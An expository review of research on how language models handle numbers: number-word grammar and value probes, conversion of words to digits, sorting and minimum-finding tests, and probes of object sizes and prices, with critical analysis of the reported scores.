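Thirty English words are enough to write every number from 0 to 999: "zero" to "nineteen", the tens from "twenty" to "ninety", "hundred" and "and". When 521 is written in words, a tokenizer can't split it into 5 and 21. But the model has to use word order, because "two hundred and three" and "three hundred and two" contain the same words.

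### Grammar and value in four languages

Johnson and colleagues tested number words in English, Japanese, Danish and French on three multilingual models: a version of BERT that covers 104 languages; DistilBERT, a smaller model that learned to imitate it; and XLM, which covers 100 languages. They froze each model and trained a probe with one hidden layer on two tasks:

- **Grammar:** decide whether a phrase is a possible number. "Five hundred" is, but "two hundred three and fifty" is not.
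- **Value:** decide which of two numbers is larger, such as "five hundred" or "six hundred".

The numbers ran from 0 to 999. Each dataset had 30,000 examples for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. To make ungrammatical phrases, Johnson and colleagues joined two numbers or put one inside the other, so 55 and 200 could give "fifty-five two hundred" or "two fifty-five hundred". They ran both tasks on bare numbers and on numbers placed in eleven sentence templates, as in "He could eat three hundred and two oranges". In the value task, both numbers of a pair went into the same template, so the sentences differed only in the number.

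The table gives the accuracy of the frozen models. Guessing gets about 0.5 on the value task.

| Task | Model | English | Japanese | Danish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, bare | BERT | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| | DistilBERT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| | XLM | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Grammar, sentences | BERT | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
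| | XLM | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Value, bare | BERT | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| | XLM | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Value, sentences | BERT | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| | XLM | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Johnson and colleagues take the grammar scores as evidence that the vectors reflect some of the rules for building numbers, but a probe could also do well without them, because ungrammatical phrases contain two numbers and so tend to be longer than grammatical ones. Johnson and colleagues limited the ungrammatical phrases to the length of the longest grammatical number. Yet one of their examples, "seventy-four six hundred and thirty-eight", has seven words, and no English number below 1,000 has more than five.

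The probe could also score well on bare numbers by memorising phrases. The range contains only 1,000 correct numbers, and each dataset has 50,000 examples. If about half the examples are grammatical, each correct number appears about 25 times, in both the training and test data.

The value scores are lower than they look. One number in ten is below 100 and so lacks the word "hundred". A probe that noticed only this word would be right whenever exactly one of the two numbers contained it, which happens in 18% of random pairs, and would guess on the rest:

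0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59.

Eleven of the twelve scores for sentences are below this. A probe that could also read how many hundreds each number has, but ignored everything after that, would have to guess only when both numbers had the same hundreds digit, in about 10% of pairs:

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95.

The best frozen score is 0.77, so the probes could not reliably extract even the hundreds from the vectors. Unfamiliar numbers do not explain the low score, because the test pairs were new combinations of numbers that also appeared in training. Each number occurs in about 100 of the 50,000 pairs, about 60 of them in the training data.

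The scores may be low because the input is just two phrases, with no request to compare them, so the vector given to the probe need not contain the result. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, the input included the question, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Linear probes on seven open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, found the right answer in 93% to 99% of cases, while the models themselves answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. But these models are also far larger than BERT and were given digits, so the high probe scores may not be due to the question.

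Bare numbers did at least as well as numbers in sentences in every case. Johnson and colleagues, who had expected sentences to help because they resemble the models' training text, suggest that the other words make the number harder to find. This fits what Deng and colleagues later found in search models.

Johnson and colleagues had also expected the regularity of each language's number words to matter, since psychologists have found that children count better in more regular languages. Japanese writes 30 as "three ten", while French builds its words for 80 and 90 on twenties. The models' results did not track regularity. French was hardest for BERT and DistilBERT on the grammar of bare numbers, but DistilBERT did better in French than in Japanese on value. The expected ranking was itself questionable, because it grouped Danish with English even though Danish also builds its tens from 50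 to 90 on twenties.

They also fine-tuned all three models. After 20 passes through the training data, validation accuracy was over 99% on both tasks in every language, except on the Danish sentence tasks, where it was 95%. The models can therefore learn the tasks, although 30,000 examples may be enough to teach a model the order of 1,000 numbers from scratch.

### Does model size explain the differences?

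BERT usually scored lowest, and Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because it is the smallest of the three models. They list 110 million parameters for BERT, 134 million for DistilBERT and about 550 million for XLM, but the figure for BERT is wrong.

*Load What You Need* (Abdaoui, Pradel and Sigel, 2020) reports that multilingual BERT has 178 million parameters. The 110 million figure is for the English BERT-base, which has the same layers but a much smaller vocabulary. The multilingual vocabulary has 119,000 entries, so its embeddings alone take 119,000 × 768, or about 91 million parameters. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) counts 92 million parameters in the embeddings and 86 million in the layers. Both Johnson and colleagues and *XTREME* (2020), a benchmark for multilingual models, mistakenly list multilingual BERT at 110 million.

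| Model | Layers | Parameters according to Johnson and colleagues | Parameters according to other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 134 million | 134–135 million |
| Multilingual BERT | 12 | 110 million | 172–178 million |
| XLM | 16 | About 550 million | 570 million |

The figures for DistilBERT come from Abdaoui and colleagues and from the model's description on Hugging Face. The figure for XLM and the lower one for BERT come from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which lists a slightly smaller vocabulary for BERT.

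DistilBERT is the smallest model, yet it beat BERT in 13 of the 16 comparisons in the accuracy table, tied in two and lost in one. Leaving out the embeddings doesn't make size a better explanation, because DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT. XLM has more than four times as many parameters as DistilBERT but beat it in only seven comparisons and lost in eight.

DistilBERT's advantage over BERT on number words does not hold in general. When Abdaoui and colleagues fine-tuned both models to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another, BERT scored 82.1% in English and DistilBERT 78.5%. The advantage on number words may therefore come from how the frozen models were read. DistilBERT's last layer is its sixth, and it may retain more information about individual words than BERT's twelfth.

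The probes may also have differed. Johnson and colleagues list the classifiers from Hugging Face's library. The DistilBERT classifier adds a new hidden layer and an output layer, while the BERT classifier adds only an output layer, on top of a layer pretrained to judge whether one sentence followed another. If they froze that pretrained layer with the rest of the model, BERT had a weaker probe than DistilBERT. Running the same probe on every layer of both models would show whether either explanation is right.

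### Converting words to digits with T5

Pal and Baral asked T5 questions such as "What is four thousand ninety nine?" They divided the 10,000 numbers from 0 to 9,999 into 4,906 for training, 2,097 for validation and 2,997 for testing. No test number appeared in training, unlike in the tests by Johnson and colleagues, but they made sure that every individual number word appeared there. They also made two smaller training sets, of about 1,300 and 900 numbers.

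They fine-tuned two versions of each model. In one, T5 wrote the answer as an ordinary number, split up by its tokenizer, and in the other it wrote each digit separately. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Written form | 4,900 examples | 1,300 examples | 900 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | Whole number | 45.31 | 1.90 | 0.33 |
| | Split digits | 69.67 | 26.89 | 0.23 |
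| T5-base | Whole number | 92.16 | 66.47 | 37.20 |
| | Split digits | 99.50 | 81.21 | 73.61 |
| T5-large | Whole number | 98.06 | 89.49 | 79.48 |
| | Split digits | 100.00 | 99.97 | 91.59 |

With the largest training set, splitting digits added 24 points for T5-small and 2 for T5-large, but T5-large had little room to improve, and its wrong answers fell from about 58 out of 2,997 to none. The benefit is clearer when training data is scarce. T5-large did better with split digits and 1,300 examples than with unsplit numbers and 4,900 examples. With 900 examples, splitting nearly doubled T5-base's score, while T5-small learned almost nothing with or without splitting.

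Splitting numbers into single digits makes the conversion more regular. "Sixty" always produces a 6 in the tens place, and the model can learn this from any number that contains the word. When T5 writes 768 as the tokens 7 and 68, it has to merge "sixty" and "eight" into one token, but in a number that is tokenized differently, the same two words may correspond to two separate tokens.

Additional training on numerical reasoning helped somewhat. Pal and Baral also tested NT5, a T5-small with such training. With split digits, it scored 73.07%, compared with 69.67% for T5-small. All these scores are for numbers below 10,000, and accuracy was far lower for larger numbers.

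### How 1990 became 1919

One of the wrong answers that Pal and Baral report is 1919 for "one thousand nine hundred ninety". To get it right, a model has to do the following:

1. Write 1 for "one thousand" and leave room for three more digits.
2. Write 9 for "nine hundred".
3. Write 9 for "ninety", in the tens place.
4. Write 0 in the units place, although no word stands for it.

The model got the first two digits right and then wrote 19 instead of 90. It may have confused "ninety" with "nineteen", which starts with the same five letters, or repeated the 19 it had just written. Pal and Baral did not test either explanation, but they noticed that errors were common in numbers with several zeros, where more of the digits have no word of their own.

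Two other errors look different. A model wrote 9172 for 9162, which has one wrong digit, and 1959 for 1960, which is off by only one but has two wrong digits. If the tokenizer splits these last two numbers into 19 and 59 or 19 and 60, the second error requires only one wrong token, close in value to the right one. A model that writes single digits would have to get two in a row wrong. Pal and Baral do not say which version produced these errors, but it cannot have been T5-large with split digits and the full training set, which made none in this range.

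### What each task requires

The phrase "four thousand ninety nine" shows how little the three tasks have in common.

To judge whether a number phrase is grammatical, a model needs information about which words can follow which. "Ninety" can follow "thousand", and "nine" can follow "ninety", but "thousand ninety four nine" is ungrammatical. This doesn't require knowing what the words mean. A person could memorise which Danish number words can follow which, and spot mistakes, without being able to count in Danish.

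To compare a number that begins "four thousand" with "three thousand nine hundred", a model needs only two facts, that four is more than three and that the thousands count for more than anything after them. A model that gives too much weight to "nine hundred" will get the comparison wrong even if it handles the grammar perfectly.

To convert the words for 4099 to digits, a model has to use every word and put a 0 in the hundreds place because "hundred" is missing. T5 got this example right. But the conversion doesn't require any sense of size, because a table that pairs "four" with 4 and "ninety" with 9, plus rules for the places, is enough. Neither the table nor the rules include the fact that 4,099 is more than 3,900, so a perfect numeration score doesn't show that a model can compare numbers.

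Comparison and conversion scores can't be judged on the same scale. Guessing gets half of all comparisons right but only one in 10,000 conversions to a four-digit number. A model that gets each of the four digits right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole number right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

### From digits to words in newer models

Speech software has to convert in the other direction, reading 123 as "one hundred twenty three". In 2022, the linguist Richard Sproat challenged researchers to do this and similar tasks with neural networks alone, without producing readings that are fluent but wrong. T5's output of 9172 instead of 9162 is a similar error in that the wrong answer looks plausible.

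Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, returned to the challenge with six invented languages, so that no model could have seen the number words before. The languages share a basic vocabulary but combine it differently. In four of them, 2022 is:

| Language | 2022 | Word by word |
|---|---|---|
| Neoferulian | kei kero kei fotik sei | two thousand two ten two |
| Ferulian | kei kero keifti sei | two thousand twenty two |
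| Continental Ferulian | kei kero sei pa keifti | two thousand two and twenty |
| Lurefian | kero kei keifti sei | thousand two twenty two |

Li and Sproat put about 45 examples in the prompt, mostly the numbers up to 30 and the remaining tens, then asked for 500 other numbers below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) did very poorly on three of the six languages when it worked out the answers by reasoning. When it wrote a program to produce them, it got almost none completely right.

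Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four languages. In the other two, its answers differed from the reference only because of a bug in Li and Sproat's grammar. In Lurefian, "one" was meant to come before "thousand" and every other multiplier after it, but the bug also put multipliers that start with the digit 1, such as 12, 150 and 163, before it. For 163,080, Opus followed the intended rule and put 163 after "thousand", so its answer was marked wrong.

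Opus needed far fewer examples than T5-large, which reached 92% with 900. But Li and Sproat point out that a model like Opus has probably been trained on trillions of tokens in many languages, including descriptions of how number systems work, while many children learn to count from a single language.

Languages with little text online were still difficult for models in early 2026. *Tigrinya Number Verbalization* (2026) tested six leading models on 100 items in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. The models did moderately well on simple numbers but left out a required suffix meaning "and", got the teens wrong, borrowed words from Amharic, and sometimes left digits in their answers. These errors include mistakes in grammar and vocabulary as well as value.

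Unfamiliar digits cause errors too, even though they require much less new knowledge. The Devanagari numeral १७२९ uses the same place-value system as 1729, so a reader only has to learn ten symbols. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on numerical problems dropped substantially when they wrote the numbers in less common scripts. Giving the models a few worked examples or a list of each symbol's value recovered much of the loss.

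## Finding the minimum and maximum, and sorting

Finding the smallest number in a list requires a model to compare sizes, unlike converting number words to digits. Sorting requires more comparisons, because the model has to put all the numbers in order. Pal and Baral fine-tuned T5 on both tasks.

### The list tests

Each question consisted of a few fixed words, such as "Which is minimum in value among" or "Sort in descending order:", followed by the numbers. T5 wrote out either one number from the list or all of them in order, and its answer had to match exactly. Pal and Baral tested both ascending and descending order because a model could answer correctly by copying a list that happened to be in order already.

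The lists had three, five or ten whole numbers in the range 0–99, 0–999 or 0–9,999. Pal and Baral trained each size of T5 for 20 passes over the training data, kept the version that did best on validation data, and tested it on 1,000 lists. They averaged the scores over three runs.

Like Wallace and colleagues, they chose numbers close in value, but do not say how close. Two of their example lists each contain ten four-digit numbers, with ranges of 53 and 170. Another example mixes 20 and 28 with 1492, so comparing the number of digits could still help with some lists.

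### Scores within the training range

The table gives the percentage of exact matches for finding the minimum and for sorting in ascending order. The last row shows what guessing would score if every answer used only numbers from the list, without repeating any.

| Model | Range | Minimum of 3 | Minimum of 5 | Minimum of 10 | Sorting 3 | Sorting 5 | Sorting 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 0–99 | 90.5 | 86.5 | 65.9 | 54.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
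| | 0–999 | 72.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 32.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| | 0–9,999 | 59.1 | 43.5 | 30.7 | 23.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| T5-base | 0–99 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 80.6 | 87.2 | 0.4 |
| | 0–999 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 80.4 | 74.7 | 64.0 | 12.5 |
| | 0–9,999 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 63.1 | 51.1 | 15.0 |
| T5-large | 0–99 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 69.7 |
| | 0–999 | 98.3 | 96.1 | 87.4 | 95.1 | 91.8 | 61.9 |
| | 0–9,999 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 87.4 | 74.6 |
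| Guessing | | 33.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 0.8 | 0.00003 |

T5-large found the minimum or maximum in 87% to 100% of lists. It correctly sorted 58% to 76% of ten-number lists, across ascending and descending order. It scored much lower on numbers above the training range.

T5-small did not sort any list of ten numbers correctly. It sorted lists of five numbers below 10,000 correctly 1.0% of the time, hardly better than guessing. But it found the smallest of five such numbers 43.5% of the time, more than twice the rate for guessing, so it had learned something about comparing them that its sorting score doesn't reflect.

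Pal and Baral blame T5-small's poor results on its 60 million parameters, but a later experiment suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. Kreitner and colleagues trained a 117-million-parameter model only to sort lists of two to five numbers. With ordinary tokens of up to three digits, it sorted 99.9% of the lists correctly. T5-base has nearly twice as many parameters and started from pretrained weights, but it sorted only 51% to 87% of five-number lists. Kreitner and colleagues used 30 million different training examples. Pal and Baral don't report how many lists they used, but a smaller training set could explain much of the difference.

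### A list with one number out of place

One of the wrong answers that Pal and Baral print is for a list of ten numbers in descending order:

| | |
|---|---|
| Input | 4873 4880 4827 4871 4877 4846 4865 4840 4879 4836 |
| Correct order | 4880 4879 4877 4873 4871 4865 4846 4840 4836 4827 |
| Model's answer | 4880 4879 4873 4871 4865 4846 4840 4836 4827 4877 |

The model skipped 4877 and wrote it at the end. Exact match scores this answer zero. Counting the numbers in the right position gives 2 out of 10, because every number after the gap moved up one place. Counting the pairs in the right order gives 84%, because the ten numbers form 45 pairs and only the seven that combine 4877 with a smaller number are in the wrong order.

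### How much of the drop comes from the scoring

Exact match gets harder as lists get longer, even if the model is just as good at placing each number. If it places each number correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole list of n numbers right with probability pⁿ. Reversing this gives

p = (share of lists sorted correctly)^(1/n).

For T5-large sorting in ascending order, the result is:

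| Range | 3 numbers | 5 numbers | 10 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| 0–999 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 95.3% |
| 0–9,999 | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.1% |

On numbers from the widest range, T5-large's score for whole lists falls by 20 points as the lists grow from three numbers to ten, but its accuracy per number falls by only one point. If accuracy per number had stayed at 98.1%, T5-large would still have sorted only 83% of ten-number lists correctly. About 12 of the 20 points are therefore due to the scoring, which requires every number in a list to be in the right place.

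The numbers are not independent, because once the model has placed nine out of ten, only one is left. A list of ten therefore takes nine decisions. Using n − 1 in the formula gives 97.2%, 96.7% and 96.8% per decision, and the scoring then accounts for 17 of the 20 points. Errors may also cluster, since a list of very close numbers offers several chances to go wrong. If they do, the true accuracy per number is lower than the figure in the table, because the errors fall on fewer lists.

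The scoring doesn't explain the results below 100. T5-large sorted 99.9% of five-number lists in that range, which would imply about 99.8% for ten numbers, but it sorted only 69.7% of ten-number lists. It could compare these numbers well, since it found the smallest of ten every time. The gap is larger for T5-base, which found the smallest of ten numbers in 98.2% of lists but sorted only 0.4%.

Pal and Baral do not discuss this result. The model must have failed at something other than picking out the smallest number, perhaps keeping track of which numbers it had already written. They also don't report how much the three runs differed, so the average of 69.7% could come from two perfect runs and one that mostly failed.

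In the widest range, sorting looks more like repeatedly finding the minimum. T5-large found the minimum of ten numbers 94.0% of the time and the minimum of three 97.1% of the time. Nine selections in a row would all succeed in 57% of lists at the lower rate and 77% at the higher rate. The actual sorting score, 74.6%, lies between them.

### Missing, repeated and misplaced numbers

Pal and Baral report that, when sorting, the models put one number in the wrong place, left out one or two, or repeated one, but they do not say how often each error happened. In two of the other printed answers, the model again skipped a number (630 in one list, 600 in the other) and added it after the smallest. It may have kept track of which numbers it had not yet used, or it may only have learned that the answer should contain ten numbers. In another answer, the model left out 28 altogether.

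On the task of finding the minimum, one model came close, choosing 9621 from a list that also contained 9620. Another chose 630, the largest number, from 630, 628 and 627.

Pal and Baral also ran the list tests on NT5, which had done slightly better than T5-small at converting number words. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced NT5 in *NT5?!*. They trained T5-small on generated number problems, on ordinary reading questions, and finally on DROP. NT5's F1 on DROP was 70.8, compared with 45.9 for T5-small trained on DROP alone. On questions with a number as the answer, the score rose from 32 to 70.

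This training did not make NT5 better than T5-small at finding minima and maxima or at sorting, and on three-number lists its sorting score dropped by 10% to 20%. About 12% of DROP questions involve sorting, but they typically ask for one fact, such as who kicked the most field goals. Only 6% of DROP answers consist of several pieces of text, so NT5 was rarely trained to write out a list. Pal and Baral did not test whether this explains the result.

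### Choosing a position, naming an order and writing a list

Tests of ordering can ask for different kinds of answer. For the list 90, 12, 47, they look like this:

| What the model gives | Answer | Chance of guessing right with n numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the smallest number | 2 | 1/n |
| All positions in ascending order | 2, 3, 1 | 1/n! |
| The numbers in ascending order | 12, 47, 90 | 1/n! at best |

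The probe that Wallace and colleagues trained on frozen vectors chose a position in the list, so it could not miscopy a digit or output a number that wasn't there. *Thinking in Structures* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, requires models to rank images or other items and give the order as a list of positions, each appearing exactly once. It also scores pairs of items, because exact match can be too harsh on nearly correct answers.

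A model that writes out the numbers also has to copy them correctly. T5 can fail at this even when the answer is a single number. One T5 model was asked for the smallest of ten five-digit numbers, all larger than any it had trained on, and wrote 52723. The list contained 52746 and 52823, but not 52723.

Herbold (2025), in *SortBench*, scored order and copying separately. Seven language models sorted lists of 2 to 256 items, and each answer received two scores:

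- **Order:** 1 minus the average of two shares, the share of all pairs in the wrong order and the share of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order.
- **Faithfulness:** 1 minus the average of two ratios, missing items and added items, each divided by the length of the original list.

The answer that moved 4877 to the end would score 0.87 for order and 1 for faithfulness. The table shows some results for simple lists of whole numbers, decimals and English words.

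| Model | Order | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o | 0.986 | 0.955 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.998 | 0.912 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.989 | 0.709 |

These models all ordered items well and differed mainly in whether they kept the list intact. Llama's problems occurred largely on lists of 256 items. Herbold found no significant differences between the models on lists of eight items or fewer.

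A high order score can also be misleading. On some long lists, order scores rose while faithfulness fell sharply, because the models wrote sorted lists whose contents no longer matched the input. Even when the input was already sorted and the models only had to repeat it, most made some mistakes.

Sorting number words alphabetically was one of the harder tasks. o3-mini often converted the words to digits and sorted those by value, so its order score stayed high while its faithfulness score dropped. Models that didn't reason before answering did not make this mistake.

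Newer models still make copying errors on some lists. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to turn a list of measurements into a Python list without changing any values. All three failed on a substantial share of the lists, and accuracy dropped as the lists got longer.

Wen and colleagues deliberately used repeating data, such as points on a wave. They suspect that a model copies by finding the place in the input that matches what it has just written, then writing whatever comes next there. If the same stretch occurs twice, the model can continue from the wrong one. In a separate test, accuracy fell as repetition increased, which supports this explanation. Lists without repeated stretches should therefore be easier to copy. Sorting differs from copying because numbers that are adjacent in the answer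 are often far apart in the input.

### Comparing and sorting in newer models

By 2025, leading models could sort short lists almost perfectly without fine-tuning. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight such models on 500 problems per task. The lists had two to five positive or negative numbers, with up to 15 significant digits and magnitudes from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Many lists contained numbers that began with the same digits and differed only in later ones.

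The models had to find the minimum or maximum of the list, sort it, or give the letter of the interval, out of several, that contained a number. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for five of the models, with and without long written reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning | Minimum or maximum | Sorting | Interval | Tokens per sorting problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Long | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 669 |
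| | Minimal | 98.8 | 98.4 | 92.4 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 864 |
| | Minimal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 117 |
| Qwen3 235B | Long | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 1,248 |
| | None | 95.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Long | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 1,214 |
| | None | 99.8 | 99.6 | 81.4 | 34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 99.4 | 95.6 | 76.0 | 34 |

With 500 problems, a score of 99.8% means one error. Long reasoning improved sorting by at most 1.4 points in these models and used 7 to 36 times as many tokens. Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the closed models followed the instructions not to use tools, so they treat those scores as upper bounds.

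Several models that answered with little or no reasoning did worst when they had to choose a letter, even though this task requires the least writing. DeepSeek V3.1 sorted 99.6% of lists correctly but chose the letter for the right interval in only 81.4% of cases. This is probably because the model has to finish all its comparisons before it writes the letter, whereas in sorting it can choose one number at a time. T5, by contrast, did worse at writing out the whole list than at giving a single answer.

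These lists had at most five numbers, so the scores don't show how well the models sort longer ones. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) used lists of 8 to 64 whole numbers for tasks that included sorting and finding the minimum and maximum. GPT-5 got 97% right and GPT-4.1 90%, but these are averages over 14 tasks, including multiplication and division.

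The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* states that leading models often fail at simple comparisons, relying mainly on benchmarks from 2024 and 2025. Results from Kreitner and colleagues contradict this claim for numbers in ordinary decimal notation. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* also found that models made no errors when both numbers used the same notation. The task was harder when only one number was in scientific notation, and even GPT-4.1 chose the larger number only 94% of the time.

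## Quantities: objects, missing numbers and units

A model can sort a list using only the numbers in it, but it must have learned something about dogs to estimate what one weighs. Although few texts state the typical weight of a dog, many mention a dog and a weight in the same sentence, so a model trained to predict missing words may learn to associate the two.

### Reading an object's size from frozen BERT

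Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT had learned such connections for mass, length and price. Their correct answers came from Distributions over Quantities (DoQ), a 2019 collection of measurements that occur with particular nouns on web pages. DoQ gives each noun a spread of values, partly because some nouns are ambiguous: a crane can be a bird or a machine. The test had four steps:

1. Take the base-10 logarithm of every value (in grams, metres or dollars) and round it to a whole number from −2 to 9. This gives 12 buckets. A 20 kg dog weighs 20,000 g, whose logarithm is 4.3, so it goes into bucket 4, which runs from about 3.2 to 32 kg.
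2. Count what share of a noun's values falls into each bucket. These shares are the correct answer.
3. Put the noun into a sentence such as "The dog is heavy" and store BERT's final hidden state for the special token at the start.
4. Train a linear probe on these vectors and test it on other nouns.

The sentences contain no numbers, so the probe can only use what the model learned about the noun in pretraining. Changing the wording, for example from "big" to "small", made little difference.

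Zhang and colleagues compared two probes. The classification probe assigns a probability to each bucket and is trained on the noun's full distribution of values. It treats the buckets as unrelated labels, so it has to learn from the data that bucket 4 is next to bucket 5. The regression probe predicts one number, the logarithm of the noun's median value.

The table shows how often the bucket a probe rated most likely was also the noun's most common one. The baseline predicts the same distribution for every noun, the average over the training nouns.

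| Vectors and probe | Length | Mass | Price | Mass, animals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Word2vec, classification | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| ELMo, classification | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BERT, classification | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| NumBERT, classification | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| BERT, regression | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Random draw from the true spread | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | – |

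The classification probe picks the most probable bucket rather than drawing one at random, so a probe that predicted every spread exactly would score 1. BERT's score is only 24% of the way from the baseline to 1 for length, 21% for mass and 12% for price. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the last row as a loose upper limit, and BERT's 0.42 on length is a little over halfway from the baseline to that limit.

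When the probe trains only on animals, where "crane" has one meaning, BERT's accuracy on mass rises from 0.33 to 0.41. But the baseline's accuracy doubles, because animals vary less in mass than objects in general, and BERT's lead shrinks from 18 points to 11.

### Earth mover's distance, and a problem with the scores

Accuracy gives no credit for a near miss. Earth mover's distance does. It treats each spread as a row of 12 heaps of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of buckets it travels. For buckets in a row, this is

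distance = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|,

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares that the two spreads have in bucket k and all the buckets below it.

Suppose all of an object's values lie in bucket 4. Two predictions both put 0.6 in bucket 4, but one puts the remaining 0.4 in bucket 5 and the other puts it in bucket 9. Moving that 0.4 to bucket 4 takes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 units of work for the first prediction and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for the second. Mean squared error, the third measure that Zhang and colleagues used, is 0.027 for both.

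NumBERT, the version of BERT pretrained on numbers in scientific notation, was slightly less accurate than BERT for length, mass and price, and no better on mean squared error. It did better on earth mover's distance, which Zhang and colleagues consider the most robust of the three measures, scoring 0.052 against BERT's 0.056 for length, 0.057 against 0.062 for mass, and 0.051 against 0.054 for price.

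The published distances, however, look like a programming error. With the regression probe, word2vec, ELMo, BERT and NumBERT all have identical distances of 0.072 for length, 0.077 for mass and 0.087 for price. Yet their accuracy on length ranges from 0.12 to 0.24, so they must often have predicted different buckets.

This would happen if the program sorted each list of 12 probabilities by size before comparing them. A common Python function for earth mover's distance does so when it receives probabilities where it expects observations. The regression probe puts all its probability into one bucket, so its sorted list is always a single 1 and eleven 0s, whichever bucket it chose. If the largest share in the true spread is m, the average difference between the two sorted lists is

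2(1 − m) / 12 = (1 − m) / 6.

The average of m is the accuracy of a random draw from the true spread. Zhang and colleagues report this accuracy as 0.570, 0.537 and 0.476. With these values, the formula gives 0.072, 0.077 and 0.087, which match the published values.

If this happened, the scores do not depend on which buckets a probe predicted, and both predictions in the example above would score 0.067. NumBERT's lower distances would mean that its predictions are about as concentrated as the true spreads, not that they are closer to the right size. The finding that classification beats regression would also be supported only by measures that ignore near misses.

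### Comparing objects and predicting shop prices

Two further tests avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues applied the probes trained on DoQ, without further training, to pairs of objects that people had labelled. The probes had to judge, for example, whether a person is heavier than a fox, with three possible answers.

| Vectors | Classification probe | Regression probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.38 | 0.74 |
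| ELMo | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| NumBERT | 0.54 | 0.76 |

On BERT, the regression probe did no better than the baseline at finding the exact bucket for length, but here it does far better than the classification probe, so its estimates must have put objects in roughly the right order. The classification probe is at a disadvantage because it compares only top buckets, and a 6 kg fox and a 20 kg dog belong in the same one.

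NumBERT's 0.76 is close to the 0.77 that Zhang and colleagues got by looking up the answers directly in DoQ, though a model built for the task reached 0.87. Word2vec beat BERT on comparisons, even though BERT was better at picking buckets.

The second test used Amazon prices and narrower buckets, each spanning a factor of four. The probes were again trained on DoQ prices. NumBERT's accuracy was 0.18 with the classification probe and 0.27 with the regression probe, compared with 0.14 and 0.25 for BERT. These two tests are better evidence that scientific notation helps than the earth mover's distances are, although the gains are only two to five percentage points.

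### Missing numbers in news

Another way to test knowledge of quantities is to hide a number in a real sentence and ask for its size. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Numeracy-600K*, did this with 600,000 market comments from Reuters and with article titles from *The Examiner*, a crowdsourced news site. One comment says that the S&P 500 is up 1.53 points "at ___ after market open". The missing number is 1840, so the right answer is "four digits". There are eight classes, based on the part before the decimal point:

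| Share of missing numbers | Below 1 | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 0.1% | 35.2% | 30.9% | 8.7% | 24.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Comments | 23.2% | 37.5% | 25.4% | 12.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Pal and Baral fine-tuned T5 to write the missing number, then converted its answer to a class. The table compares T5 with BiGRU, a recurrent network that Chen and colleagues trained to choose a class directly.

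| Model | Titles, micro F1 | Titles, macro F1 | Comments, micro F1 | Comments, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 71.49 | 39.94 | 80.16 | 62.74 |
| T5-small | 69.87 | 31.36 | 66.11 | 34.68 |
| T5-base | 78.06 | 40.04 | 72.22 | 47.44 |
| T5-large | 81.40 | 44.64 | 80.29 | 59.16 |

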